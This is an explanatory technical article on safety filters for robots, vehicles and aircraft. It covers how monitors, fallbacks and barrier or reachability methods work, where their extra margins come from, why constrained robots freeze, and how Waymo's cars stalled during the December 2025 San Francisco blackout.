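# Conservative safety filters and the pressure to relax their constraints

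## What is a safety filter, and when is it too conservative?

A safety filter is a component that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. It checks each action the controller proposes and replaces or modifies any that would leave the machine unable to avoid failure. Engineers fit these filters to cars, drones, walking robots and aircraft, largely because the controllers they would like to use, especially neural networks, are too complex to prove safe. A filter is easier to verify because, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the proof covers only the filter and gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. But filters sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong. A very conservative filter makes a robot slow down, swerve or stand still, which gives its operators a reason to weaken the filter or switch it off.

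The controller behind the filter is called the task policy, and it can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16's automatic ground-collision system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), the task policy is a human driver with a steering wheel and pedals in a racing simulator. The task policy can also be a language model. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical filter that changes a chatbot's reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

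### Monitor, fallback and intervention rule

Filters differ widely in their mathematics, but *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) identifies the same three parts in all of them. The monitor tests whether a proposed action would compromise future safety. The fallback is a manoeuvre that keeps the machine safe, such as full braking in a car or the wings-level pull-up in the F-16. The intervention rule determines what happens when an action fails the test. Some rules switch straight to the fallback, while others search for the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

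These parts work in a loop. Sensors measure the current state, the task policy proposes an action, and the monitor tests it. The machine then carries out either that action or the filter's substitute. The loop can be very fast. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) ran a filter on an electric motor drive with a cycle of 150 microseconds.

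The monitor allows an action only if the fallback would still work from the state the action leads to. So whenever the filter rejects an action, a working fallback is already available, because the monitor confirmed it in the previous cycle. If the machine starts in a state from which the fallback works, it stays in such states, whatever the task policy proposes.

### The states a filter protects

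For example, suppose a cart is rolling at 2 m/s straight towards a wall, and its brakes can decelerate it at 2 m/s². With speed v and deceleration a, its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 4/4 = 1 m.

The failure set contains every state in which the unacceptable thing has happened, here those in which the cart has reached the wall. Staying out of this set now is not enough, because failure may already be unavoidable. A cart half a metre from the wall at 2 m/s has hit nothing yet, but no action can prevent the collision. Hobbs and colleagues work through the same case with a car and call such states inevitable collisions.

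A safe set is a collection of states, all outside the failure set, in which every state has some action that keeps the system inside the collection. A system that starts there can therefore avoid failure indefinitely. Small safe sets are easy to find. For example, the states in which the cart is stationary and clear of the wall form a safe set, but a filter that enforced it would never let the cart move. Hsu and colleagues remark that "hard-to-please customers" might return such a robot. Larger safe sets are more useful, and the largest possible one, the maximal safe set, contains all states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure indefinitely. For the cart, these are the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/2a.

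The ideal filter is the least-restrictive one, which intervenes only when the proposed action would take the system out of the maximal safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states this as two conditions: every action the filter outputs is safe, and every safe action passes through unchanged. On the cart, such a filter does nothing until the wall is 1 m away and then brakes as hard as it can. For most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute this filter exactly, so engineers use an approximation or a smaller safe set.

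### Three families of filter

Reachability filters aim at the maximal safe set directly. They rest on a safety value V, which is the smallest distance from failure that the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. Where g is the present distance from the failure set, V satisfies

V(now) = min{ g(now), the largest V(next) that any action can achieve }.

A computer can solve this equation by starting from V = g and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. For a cart moving towards the wall, the solution is V = d − v²/2a, where d is the distance to the wall. From 3 m away at 2 m/s, the cart can stop with 2 m to spare. The states with V of zero or more form the maximal safe set, and the action that makes V(next) largest is the fallback. The simplest filter of this kind switches to the fallback when the proposed action would make V negative. But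 solving the equation on a grid takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Neural networks can approximate V for much larger systems, but without the guarantee.

Control barrier functions ask for less. The designer looks for a function h that is positive inside some safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter then limits how fast h may fall. In discrete time the condition is

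h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now),

with γ greater than 0 and at most 1. The intervention rule picks the action closest to the proposed one that meets the condition. With γ = 1 the condition only forbids leaving the safe set. With γ near 0 the system may hardly use up any of its remaining margin in one step, so the filter intervenes early (and, as a rule, more smoothly).

On the cart, V itself can serve as h. Suppose the filter runs ten times a second. At a steady 2 m/s, the cart uses up 0.2 m of h per cycle, so the filter lets it hold its speed as long as γ · h is at least 0.2 m. With γ = 1, the cart can hold its speed until the wall is 1.2 m away, which is the braking distance plus one cycle of travel. With γ = 0.2, the filter begins to slow the cart when the wall is 2 m away. For more complicated systems, finding h is the hard part. There is no general method, and the functions designers find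 often protect a set much smaller than the maximal one.

Predictive filters do not compute such a function in advance. They use model predictive control, in which a computer uses a model of the machine to plan a short series of actions, carries out the first, and plans again in the next cycle. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turned this method into a filter for controllers that learn by trial and error. In Hsu and colleagues' general form, the computer looks for a plan that begins with an action as close as possible to the proposed one, avoids failure throughout, and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. If the proposed action can begin such a plan, it passes unchanged. If the computer finds no plan, it can still use the rest of the previous one.

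Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation, replaces the search with one fixed fallback and simulates only that. How often it intervenes depends heavily on the fallback. If the cart's fallback brakes at 1 m/s², the simulated stop takes 2 m, so the filter must step in about 2 m from the wall, even though the cart's brakes could stop it in half that distance.

### When the model comes from data

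The cart's filter works only because someone specified what the brakes can do. For many machines, that information now comes from a model learned from data, so the guarantee depends on how well the model fits. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter handled this by using a data-driven model with an uncertainty that varies with the state and the action. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge that even minor deviations from a predictive filter's assumptions can make it fail. The operational design domain is the engineering term for the conditions under which those assumptions hold.

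In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) ran a small experiment with barrier filters on a simulated racing car, setting γ to 0.08 (cautious) or 0.55 (permissive). While the track had the friction that the filter assumed, neither version crashed in 60 laps, and the cautious one took 31.4 seconds a lap against 30.4, so the extra caution slowed the car without preventing any crashes. Then they lowered the friction from 1.05 to 0.6 without updating the filter. The permissive version crashed in 10 of 60 laps, and the cautious one in none. The results are preliminary and come only from simulation, but they show that whether a safety margin is excessive depends on the real track, which the designer knows only through a model.

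Filters that work from camera images rely on a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short internal code and predicts how each action will change that code. *AnySafe* (2025) describes how to train a reachability filter inside such a model by solving the equation for V on predicted futures. Errors in those predictions then carry over into V. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this by comparing the predicted code with the one produced from the next observation, using the gap to derive a range of plausible errors, and taking the lowest V in that range. This makes the filter more cautious when the model has recently been wrong.

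Better prediction does not fix every problem of this kind because, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, a filter can distinguish only what the code preserves. If the network gives the same code to a cart 1.2 m from the wall and a cart 0.8 m from it, the filter has to treat them alike, so it will either stop the first cart unnecessarily or let the second continue without enough room.

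### Blocking unsafe actions and blocking safe ones

A filter is conservative to the extent that it blocks or alters actions that would have been safe. Applying this definition requires knowing what would have happened without the filter's intervention, but researchers have found several ways to avoid this requirement.

Where the maximal safe set can be computed, other methods can be checked against it. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* for a simulated car on a race track, with five state variables. They called a state "false safe" if a method wrongly accepted it and "false unsafe" if the method wrongly rejected it, so the false unsafe rate measures conservatism. One hand-built barrier function had a false safe rate of 25.5% and a false unsafe rate of 12.9%, so a method can be too strict in some places and too lax in others. A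 neural barrier function accepted no unsafe states but had a false unsafe rate of 36.8%. It caused no collisions, and its car got further round the track than with any other method, including the exact maximal safe set. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network was accurate in the regions that mattered for the task. Wrongly rejecting safe states does little harm if the task doesn't require entering them.

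Borquez and Fisac's definition of conservativeness doesn't require a known correct answer. One filter is at least as conservative as another if, whatever the task policy proposes, it always keeps at least as much margin to the unsafe states, as measured by the same monitor. This ranks filters against each other but doesn't establish whether even the most permissive of them is too strict.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies one cause of excessive conservatism in the test some filters use. A filter with a fixed fallback checks whether that fallback would still succeed, so it can intervene even when the task policy might have stayed safe on its own. For example, a filter that simulates only braking may brake when the driver was about to steer round an obstacle. A least-restrictive filter avoids this, at least when the model is exact, because the car never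 leaves the maximal safe set if the driver's own manoeuvre would have worked.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter's two possible errors in terms of alarms. A false alarm, or nuisance intervention, is an override when no violation was imminent. A missed detection is a dangerous action that gets through. Even a correct override can be unwelcome, since it takes control away and slows the machine down. To someone riding on the cart, braking at 1 m feels much the same as braking at 2 m, and the rider may complain in either case that the filter gets in the way.

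Braking 1 m from the wall is a necessary restriction because the cart needs that distance to stop. Braking at 2 m is conservative because it adds a metre of margin. As long as the brakes deliver their 2 m/s², moving the braking point from 2 m to 1.5 m gives the cart more freedom without causing a collision. Moving it from 1 m to 0.9 m sends the cart into the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

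## Where do the extra safety margins come from?

The cart can stop within 1 m only if its brakes deliver the full 2 m/s², the filter reacts at once and the sensors report the true distance to the wall. Designers can rarely count on all of this, so they add margin for each thing that could go wrong. They also accept some extra margin in order to use safe sets that are much easier to compute and check.

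### Safe sets with simple shapes

The cart's maximal safe set has a curved edge because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose a designer prefers a straight edge and requires the cart to stay at least one second's travel from the wall. For speeds up to 2 m/s, this rule defines a safe set, since under full braking the required distance shrinks at least as fast as the actual distance. But at 2 m/s the cart has to start braking 2 m from the wall, twice the distance it needs, and at 1 m/s it has to stay 1 m away when 0.25 m would be enough. The designer can't reduce these margins by choosing a shorter time, because a cart at the edge of the set at 2 m/s would then leave it even under full braking.

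In larger systems, it is hard to tell how much of the maximal safe set a simple shape excludes unless that set is known, as it was for the simulated race car that Wang and colleagues used. The learned methods they tested produced boundaries that lay mostly inside the true one, so filters based on them would turn the car back earlier than necessary. The classical methods generally struggled to recover the set at all.

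### Weak brakes, late commands and imprecise sensors

In every state of a robust safe set, at least one action must keep the system inside the set for all disturbances within limits the designer chooses. A designer concerned about a wet floor or a heavy load might assume that the cart's brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 4/3 ≈ 1.33 m.

Safety margins can also come from designing for an artificial disturbance. Wabersich and colleagues wanted a filter that could bring a system back after it had strayed outside the safe set, which requires keeping some control power in reserve. To secure that reserve, they designed the set to withstand an artificial disturbance and then scaled it down by a constant factor. The smaller set makes the filter more restrictive even if nothing ever disturbs the system.

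Delay adds margin because the machine keeps moving while the filter works. If the cart's filter takes 0.2 s to measure, compute and act, the cart travels 0.4 m before it starts to brake. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, worked out the corresponding margin for barrier filters. Their filter needs up to T seconds to compute an action, and the previous action stays in force in the meantime. Each new action therefore has to satisfy the barrier condition with an amount δ to spare, where

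δ > (a + b)T + κ.

The rate b is the fastest that the condition can worsen for the new action while the computer is still computing it. The rate a is the corresponding limit for an action already in force, which has to remain safe through the next computation. The constant κ is a small buffer that gives the filter time to detect that it needs a new action. Both rates are worst cases over the whole safe set, so the condition usually worsens more slowly than the margin allows for. The filter also waits the full T seconds before applying an action, even if the computer finishes early.

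Ogri and colleagues tested this on a simulated spacecraft approaching a target, with a delay of 0.05 s. The formula required a margin δ of at least 0.0144, and they used 0.0153. The largest δ the thrusters could satisfy everywhere in the safe set was 0.0163, which the formula would require at a delay of about 0.057 s. A filter without the extra margin briefly broke its barrier condition, although the spacecraft never left the safe set in that run.

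The analysis assumes that the filter knows the spacecraft's exact state, so sensing error would require a further margin. If the cart's range sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 m, the filter has to treat the wall as 0.1 m closer than it appears. For a robot moving among obstacles, the filter has to treat every obstacle as larger by the same margin, which can rule out a narrow passage.

With all three allowances, the cart brakes 1.83 m from the wall. The total depends strongly on speed:

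| | At 2 m/s | At 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance with full brakes | 1.00 m | 4.00 m |
| Extra distance if the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s² | 0.33 m | 1.33 m |
| Travel during a 0.2 s delay | 0.40 m | 0.80 m |
| Sensing error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Distance at which the filter must act | 1.83 m | 6.23 m |

### Adding up worst cases

On a dry floor, with a quick response and an accurate sensor, a cart that starts braking fully 1.83 m from the wall stops 0.83 m short of it. Its passengers would see this on nearly every run. The designer adds the allowances together because the guarantee covers every combination of conditions within the assumed limits, including all three worst cases at once. If each worst case occurred independently on one run in a hundred, all three would coincide on one run in a million, but the filter would still brake early on every run.

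A designer who knew that the three errors were independent could use a smaller margin. If each allowance represented the same number of standard deviations of a random error, the usual rule would combine them as √(0.33² + 0.40² + 0.10²) = 0.53 m, and the cart could brake at 1.53 m. But this margin wouldn't guarantee safety when all three errors are at their worst together, and independence is a strong assumption. Cold weather, for example, might put ice on the floor and frost on the sensor at the same time. Some allowances also cover effects that aren't random. If the filter takes 0.2 s in every cycle, the cart needs the 0.4 m every time, so that part of the margin isn't conservative.

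### Prediction errors that build up

Filters that plan several steps ahead need more margin for the later steps, because each prediction builds on the previous one and its errors. Suppose a learned model of the cart can misjudge the change in speed by up to 0.05 m/s in each 0.1 s step. After one second, the predicted speed may be off by 0.5 m/s and the predicted position by about 0.3 m. After two seconds, the position may be off by about 1 m, so a filter that checks two-second plans against this worst case would need about a metre of margin for the model's errors alone.

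Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, made this calculation for a robot that plans inside a learned world model. They bounded the error of a single step by conformal prediction, a statistical method that runs a model on data kept out of its training, ranks the errors, and picks a bound that only a chosen small share of new errors should exceed. At each step, their planner's margin adds up how far the error from each earlier step could have pushed the robot towards the constraint by then. The planner also works out in advance how the robot will correct its course. These corrections can shrink the effects of older errors, so the margin may grow more slowly than it does for the cart.

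Much of this margin was necessary. In a simulation where two robot arms moved a rope around an obstacle, the planner avoided the obstacle in every run with the margins and in only 69% of runs without them. It reached the goal about as often either way (89% of runs with the margins and 92% without, a difference of a run or two).

### Splitting a risk budget

Some designers set a limit on risk instead of planning for the worst case. They might accept a 5% chance that the cart comes too close to the wall at some point in a 20-step plan. They usually enforce this limit by setting a separate one for each step. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so if each of the 20 steps has a risk of at most 0.25%, the whole plan has a risk of at most 5%. Nath and colleagues split their risk evenly in this way,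 as does *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (2019).

The split widens the margin. If the error in the cart's position follows a normal distribution, limiting the risk at a single moment to 5% requires a margin of 1.64 standard deviations, and limiting it to 0.25% requires 2.81. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, the margin rises from about 8 cm to 14 cm.

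Whether the additional 6 cm is excessive depends on how the errors at different steps are related. If they are independent, the cart has 20 separate chances to fail, and the true risk is 1 − 0.9975²⁰ = 4.9%. The filter then uses almost the entire budget, so nearly all of the wider margin is necessary. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) defends the method by arguing that the loss is very small when violations are nearly independent and the risk limit is below about 1%.

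But errors often persist from one step to the next. Suppose the range sensor's error is fixed for the whole run. The cart then breaks the limit at every step or at none, so the true risk is only 0.25%, and a margin of 1.64 standard deviations would have met the 5% target. In this case, the split makes the filter 20 times stricter than the designer asked for. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) identifies this neglect of correlations as the reason planners that rely on Boole's inequality are conservative. Most real systems probably fall between the two cases, since a sensor can have both a fixed error and random noise.

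Checking more often makes the problem worse. If the cart's computer divides the same two seconds into 200 steps, each step's risk allowance falls to 0.025% and the margin rises to 3.48 standard deviations, although the cart follows the same path and is in no more danger. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) describes this growing gap between the summed risk and the true risk, and warns that it can lead a planner to reject acceptable paths. A planner that uses Boole's inequality must also account for obstacles, dividing its total allowance by the number of steps times the number of obstacles (*CC-VPSTO*, 2024), so ten obstacles over 20 steps also leave 0.025% for each check.

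A related error arises when a planner penalizes risk at every step. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), a policy based on Boole's inequality is penalized for every step the system spends outside the safe area, so one long excursion counts as many violations. The paper proposes penalizing only the first violation.

For learned models, a lower risk limit per step also requires more data. Under Nath and colleagues' rule, a 5% limit on a single step needs at least 19 held-out examples, and a 0.25% limit needs at least 399. With fewer examples, the error bound becomes infinite and no plan can satisfy the constraints.

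### Filters inside a learned world model

A filter that works from camera images also has to handle situations that were missing from its world model's training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, do this by treating high uncertainty as a failure. They train several networks to make the same prediction and measure how much the results differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter adds the predicted state to the failure set and treats it like a collision.

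The filter then solves the equation for V with this larger failure set, so it also rejects states from which the robot could no longer avoid the unfamiliar ones. For example, if the cart's training data contained nothing from the last half-metre before the wall, the filter would treat that half-metre as part of the wall and brake 1.5 m away.

Seo and colleagues choose the threshold by conformal prediction, so that predictions about familiar situations rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms on familiar data but guarantees nothing about unfamiliar data. In a simulated car, the calibrated filter accepted 93% of safe states and rejected 95% of unsafe ones. When they made the threshold stricter by 0.3, the filter accepted only 85% of safe states and rejected 96% of unsafe ones, so the extra caution improved safety very little. Loosening the threshold by the same amount made the filter far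 more dangerous. It accepted 98% of safe states but rejected only 43% of unsafe ones.

The way a filter measures uncertainty also affects how often it intervenes. Seo and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which a simulated robot arm pulled the middle block out of a stack of three. With a filter that ignored uncertainty, 7% of actions were changed and 30% of trials failed. Checking for disagreement between the networks cut failures to 20%, but the filter changed 38% of actions and left 8% of trials unfinished. A third filter used a measure that didn't separate the model's lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness in the task. It changed 51% of actions and left 28% of trials unfinished, while 18% failed.

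*When World Models Lie* reports that Seo and colleagues' filter often stalled on a harder task, where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The networks probably disagreed more often there because the scenes and movements were more varied. The paper's alternative method, which takes the lowest V within a range around the predicted code, has excess margin too. Some codes in the range may correspond to no physically possible scene, yet the filter still guards against them. The range also starts each run at its maximum width, because the filter has not yet observed any errors from which to estimate a smaller one.

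Calibration can also correct V directly. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) simulate the fallback from many sample states and record how much V overstated the safety the fallback achieved. They then subtract from V a fixed amount large enough to cover all but a chosen share of these overestimates. Because the amount is the same everywhere, the filter intervenes early even where V was accurate. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) instead adjust the switching point during operation, based on the filter's recent errors.

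In *AnySafe*, the user shows the filter an image of an outcome to avoid, and a calibrated threshold determines how similar a state must be to that image to count as a failure. The user also sets α, the share of true failures that the similarity test may miss. *AnySafe* compared α = 0.1 with α = 0.01 on a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table, replaying 15 sweeps at each level. Both settings kept the objects out of the forbidden region, but α = 0.01 made the filter intervene earlier and leave a wider gap.

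The experimenters measured such gaps in a simulated car, using thresholds calibrated for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m. The car's closest approaches averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. Part of the difference may come from a small fixed margin they had added to every threshold.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* shows that a filter blocks more safe actions when it is allowed to miss fewer unsafe ones. In its test, a simulated ball moves through a maze with a randomly placed block, and the filter brakes the ball whenever it rejects a push. A filter that used the world model's own latent code blocked 10.5% of safe actions when it was allowed to miss up to 10% of unsafe ones. It blocked 30% when the limit was 2%, and 67% when the limit was 0.2%.

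Part of the problem was that the code did not record the block's position. A test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing both pushes in 484 pairs and allowing both in the other 116.

A separate network, trained only to recognise unsafe actions, produced a code that did record the block. With this code, the filter refused 16% of safe actions at the 2% level and 28% at the 0.2% level. Adding the safety labels to the world model's own training did not help, and that filter still refused 32% at the 2% level. But missing information explains only some of the refusals. When the experimenters gave the same kind of classifier the exact positions of the ball and the block, it still refused 26% of safe actions at the 2% level, which suggests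 that the classifier itself also caused some of the refusals.

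## Why do constrained robots stop moving?

A robot freezes when its constraints rule out every action that would make progress. The margins that designers add for weak brakes, late commands and poor predictions each rule out some actions. A robot with a single wall ahead still has many actions left, but in a crowd or a narrow doorway the forbidden regions can join up so that it can only stand still.

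### Predictions that cover every path

Trautman and Krause (2010) named this failure the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. They observed that once the surroundings become complex enough, a planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes needless detours. Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a usable path typically still exists.

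The most obvious cause is that predictions become less certain the further ahead they are made. Suppose the cart enters a hall 6 m wide while two people walk towards it, 3 m apart and each 1.5 m from a side wall. The planner expects them to keep walking straight but allows for sideways drift with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. If it avoids everywhere within two standard deviations of their expected paths, each person blocks a strip 1.2 m wide one second ahead, leaving a 1.8 m gap that the cart could pass through. Three seconds ahead, each strip is 3.6 m wide and together they cover the whole hall, so a planner that looks that far ahead finds no way through.

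Researchers first tried to shrink the strips. Some built more accurate models of how individual people walk. Others kept the uncertainty fixed at its current level, reasoning that the robot would take new measurements and replan before it reached anyone. Trautman accepts that this works when the crowd is sparse enough.

But Trautman and Krause made the stronger claim that individual predictions and their uncertainty have little to do with freezing. If four people walk down the hall shoulder to shoulder, no gap is wide enough for the cart, even when the planner predicts each person's path perfectly. The cart must wait or go round, even if the people would happily step aside. The prediction is perfect only if the robot is not there. What people will do depends on how the robot moves, and a planner that predicts first and plans afterwards leaves this out.

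"Little to do with" is too strong as a general statement. In the example with two people, better predictions would have opened a path, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) still lists growing uncertainty as a cause. The argument does show that better individual predictions can't be enough in a dense crowd, where people get through only because they make room for each other.

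### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict everyone's path at once, including the robot's. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, extended the method to people with several possible destinations. The planner first works out how likely each path is for each person alone. It then considers a complete set of paths, one for each person and one for the robot, and multiplies their probabilities together. Finally, for every pair and every time step, it multiplies the result by

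1 − α · exp(−d / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two at that moment, α sets the strength of the effect and h sets the safety margin.

With α = 1 and h = 0.5, for distances in metres, this factor is 0 on contact, 0.63 at 0.5 m and 0.98 at 2 m. A set of paths in which two people collide is therefore impossible, and one in which they brush past each other is unlikely. The most likely set can be one in which the robot heads for a narrow gap while the people on either side shift a little. The planner looks for the most likely set, the robot takes the first step of its path in that set, and the process repeats with new measurements.

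Trautman and colleagues tested the method at lunchtime in a university cafeteria. Over about three months, they recorded 488 runs in which a wheeled robot had to travel 6 m through a busy area of 20 m². At densities near one person per square metre, the joint planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted people individually behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Ignoring cooperation made the robot more dangerous as well as less efficient, because its evasive manoeuvres carried their own risks. Trautman describes one run in which the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

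An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which the experimenters say probably influenced the crowd. Diners hardly noticed the first version in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, so the experimenters made it more conspicuous by giving it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

Joint prediction works only if people make room for the robot. Someone who is looking at a phone or can't move aside quickly may not yield, and by then the robot has committed to a gap that doesn't open. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a correct prediction of how people behave, and that this assumption is presumably untrue. A safety filter that must guarantee safety against anything a pedestrian might do can't make this assumption, because its guarantee would then cover only people who cooperate as predicted.

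Some methods reduce freezing without relying on people to cooperate. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) defines freezing geometrically. A robot that must keep a distance Ω from everyone freezes when the people ahead stand within Ω of it and less than 2Ω from their neighbours. The program identifies pedestrians who are about to cross the robot's path, predicts where they will be a moment later, and draws a boundary around those positions. The robot then makes the smallest turn that avoids the enclosed area. In difficult test scenarios, this cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. The robot has to take a detour, however, and Sathyamoorthy and colleagues concede that beyond a certain crowd density it is hard to avoid freezing completely unless people cooperate.

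### Losing performance before stopping

A robot can lose much of its performance before it freezes. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) point out in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that in the cafeteria experiments performance fell about threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, but the robot did not freeze until 0.55. In the 20 m² test area, that range is 4 to 11 people. A robot that creeps or swerves among five people has the same problem as one that stands still among twelve, so an operator who counts only complete stops will miss most of it.

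Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to "pacing mismatch", a misjudgement of how willing people are to share space. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian approach opposite sides of a door that is wide enough for both. A planner that predicts the pedestrian's path before planning the robot's expects the pedestrian to walk straight through the middle, so the robot dodges unnecessarily.

Joint prediction does not fix this case by itself. The planner now predicts that the pedestrian will adapt, but it estimates their flexibility from how they walk in open space and never updates that estimate. It predicts that only one of the two can pass at a time and that the pedestrian will slow down, then dart through the gap, so it plans an equally aggressive move for the robot. When Sun and colleagues let the planner update its estimate of both parties' flexibility at every step, it predicted that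 the pedestrian would keep closer to one side near the door, and the two passed through together. This was one example with one simulated pedestrian, and they acknowledge that the method isn't yet practical for real robots. But it shows that the same modelling error can make a robot too timid or too aggressive, so making a timid robot bolder may only replace one fault with the other.

### Constraints that close a passable gap

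A robot can also freeze when nobody is nearby. In *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026), Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues sent a four-legged robot to inspect underground corridors, with a barrier filter that used laser measurements of its surroundings. In one test, an object left near a door narrowed the passage, though the robot could still have fitted through.

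The first version of the filter kept the robot's centre at least 0.8 m from every point that the laser detected, so it blocked any gap narrower than 1.6 m, however slim the robot was. The gap between the door and the object was narrower than that, and the robot stopped in front of it. The planner had also placed its next target inside the forbidden area, so the task policy kept commanding the robot forward and the filter kept counteracting those commands.

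The second version used an ellipse fitted to the robot's body, reaching 0.9 m from the centre to the front and back and 0.45 m to each side. A robot pointing straight ahead can then pass through a gap only slightly wider than 0.9 m, and with this filter the robot got through the doorway. The improvement came from removing margin at the sides, where the robot's body didn't need it. In front and behind, the ellipse keeps more room than the circle did.

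The ellipse's drawback is that the space it needs depends on which way the robot is facing. The robot can drive through a 1.2 m passage but can't turn round in it, because turning on the spot would require 1.8 m. The filter has to account for this whenever the robot rotates. It also has to handle hundreds of laser points at once, so it merges their conditions into one smooth function that is never greater than the smallest of them. This makes the calculation fast enough for a small onboard computer but adds some margin.

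### Resting points away from the goal

Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal behind a wall that crosses its path at an angle. A filter that picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one removes the part of the motion that points into the wall, so the robot slides along it. If a second wall meets the first in a corner between the robot and the goal, sliding along either wall would take the robot into the other. When the corner is square and the robot faces it head-on, the closest permitted velocity is zero, and the robot stays there indefinitely. It could back out and go around, but backing out is further than stopping from the action the task policy proposes. The filter compares actions only for the present moment and doesn't consider whether they would help the robot reach the goal later.

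A robot with a safety filter can stop short of its goal even when no obstacle blocks the way. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, studied barrier filters for systems with linear equations and several straight-edged limits. The goal and the straight line to it from any permitted state both lie inside the permitted region. The task policy would always reach the goal without the filter, but the filter can make the system come to rest somewhere else. They proved that these other resting points always lie on the edge of the permitted region. When several limits apply at once, there can be several such points or a continuous line of them.

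One example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. The goal is to bring both to zero while x₂ stays between −1 and 1. The task policy would sometimes let x₂ overshoot its limit on the way, which the filter forbids. In two cases, the filter keeps x₂ within its limits but the system never reaches the goal. If the system reaches x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, it stays there, because the filter cancels exactly the push from the task policy that is needed to reach the goal. If it starts at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the control effort that keeps x₂ at its limit drives x₁ away from zero, and x₁ grows as eᵗ, reaching about 150 after five seconds.

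A more permissive setting would not remove these resting points, because the parameter that controls how early a barrier filter begins to intervene drops out of the equations for them. Changing it alters how the system approaches the points but not where they are. Mousavi and colleagues give designers a test to run in advance, which searches for a single measure of distance from the goal that shrinks under every combination of active limits. If such a measure exists, the system always reaches the goal. The test is itself conservative, because the system may still reach the goal when the test finds no such measure.

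### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the streets, and many stopped. Some waited at the edge of an intersection with their hazard lights blinking. Fortune (2025) reported that others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them.

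Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could also request confirmation from a remote operator that it was safe to proceed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the operator advises the car but does not drive it. The car waits until the operator answers, so the confirmation step works much like a safety filter whose fallback is to stand still.

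According to a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's utilities regulator, the company detected some dark traffic signals from noon onwards, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers began to slow. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

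A system that relies on remote operators can work well for hours and then fail quickly, because a queue grows only when requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. Suppose the operators can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 a minute, a car waits a few seconds. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after 20 minutes a new request has 200 others ahead of it and waits five minutes. Waymo had used the same procedure in smaller outages without this problem. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

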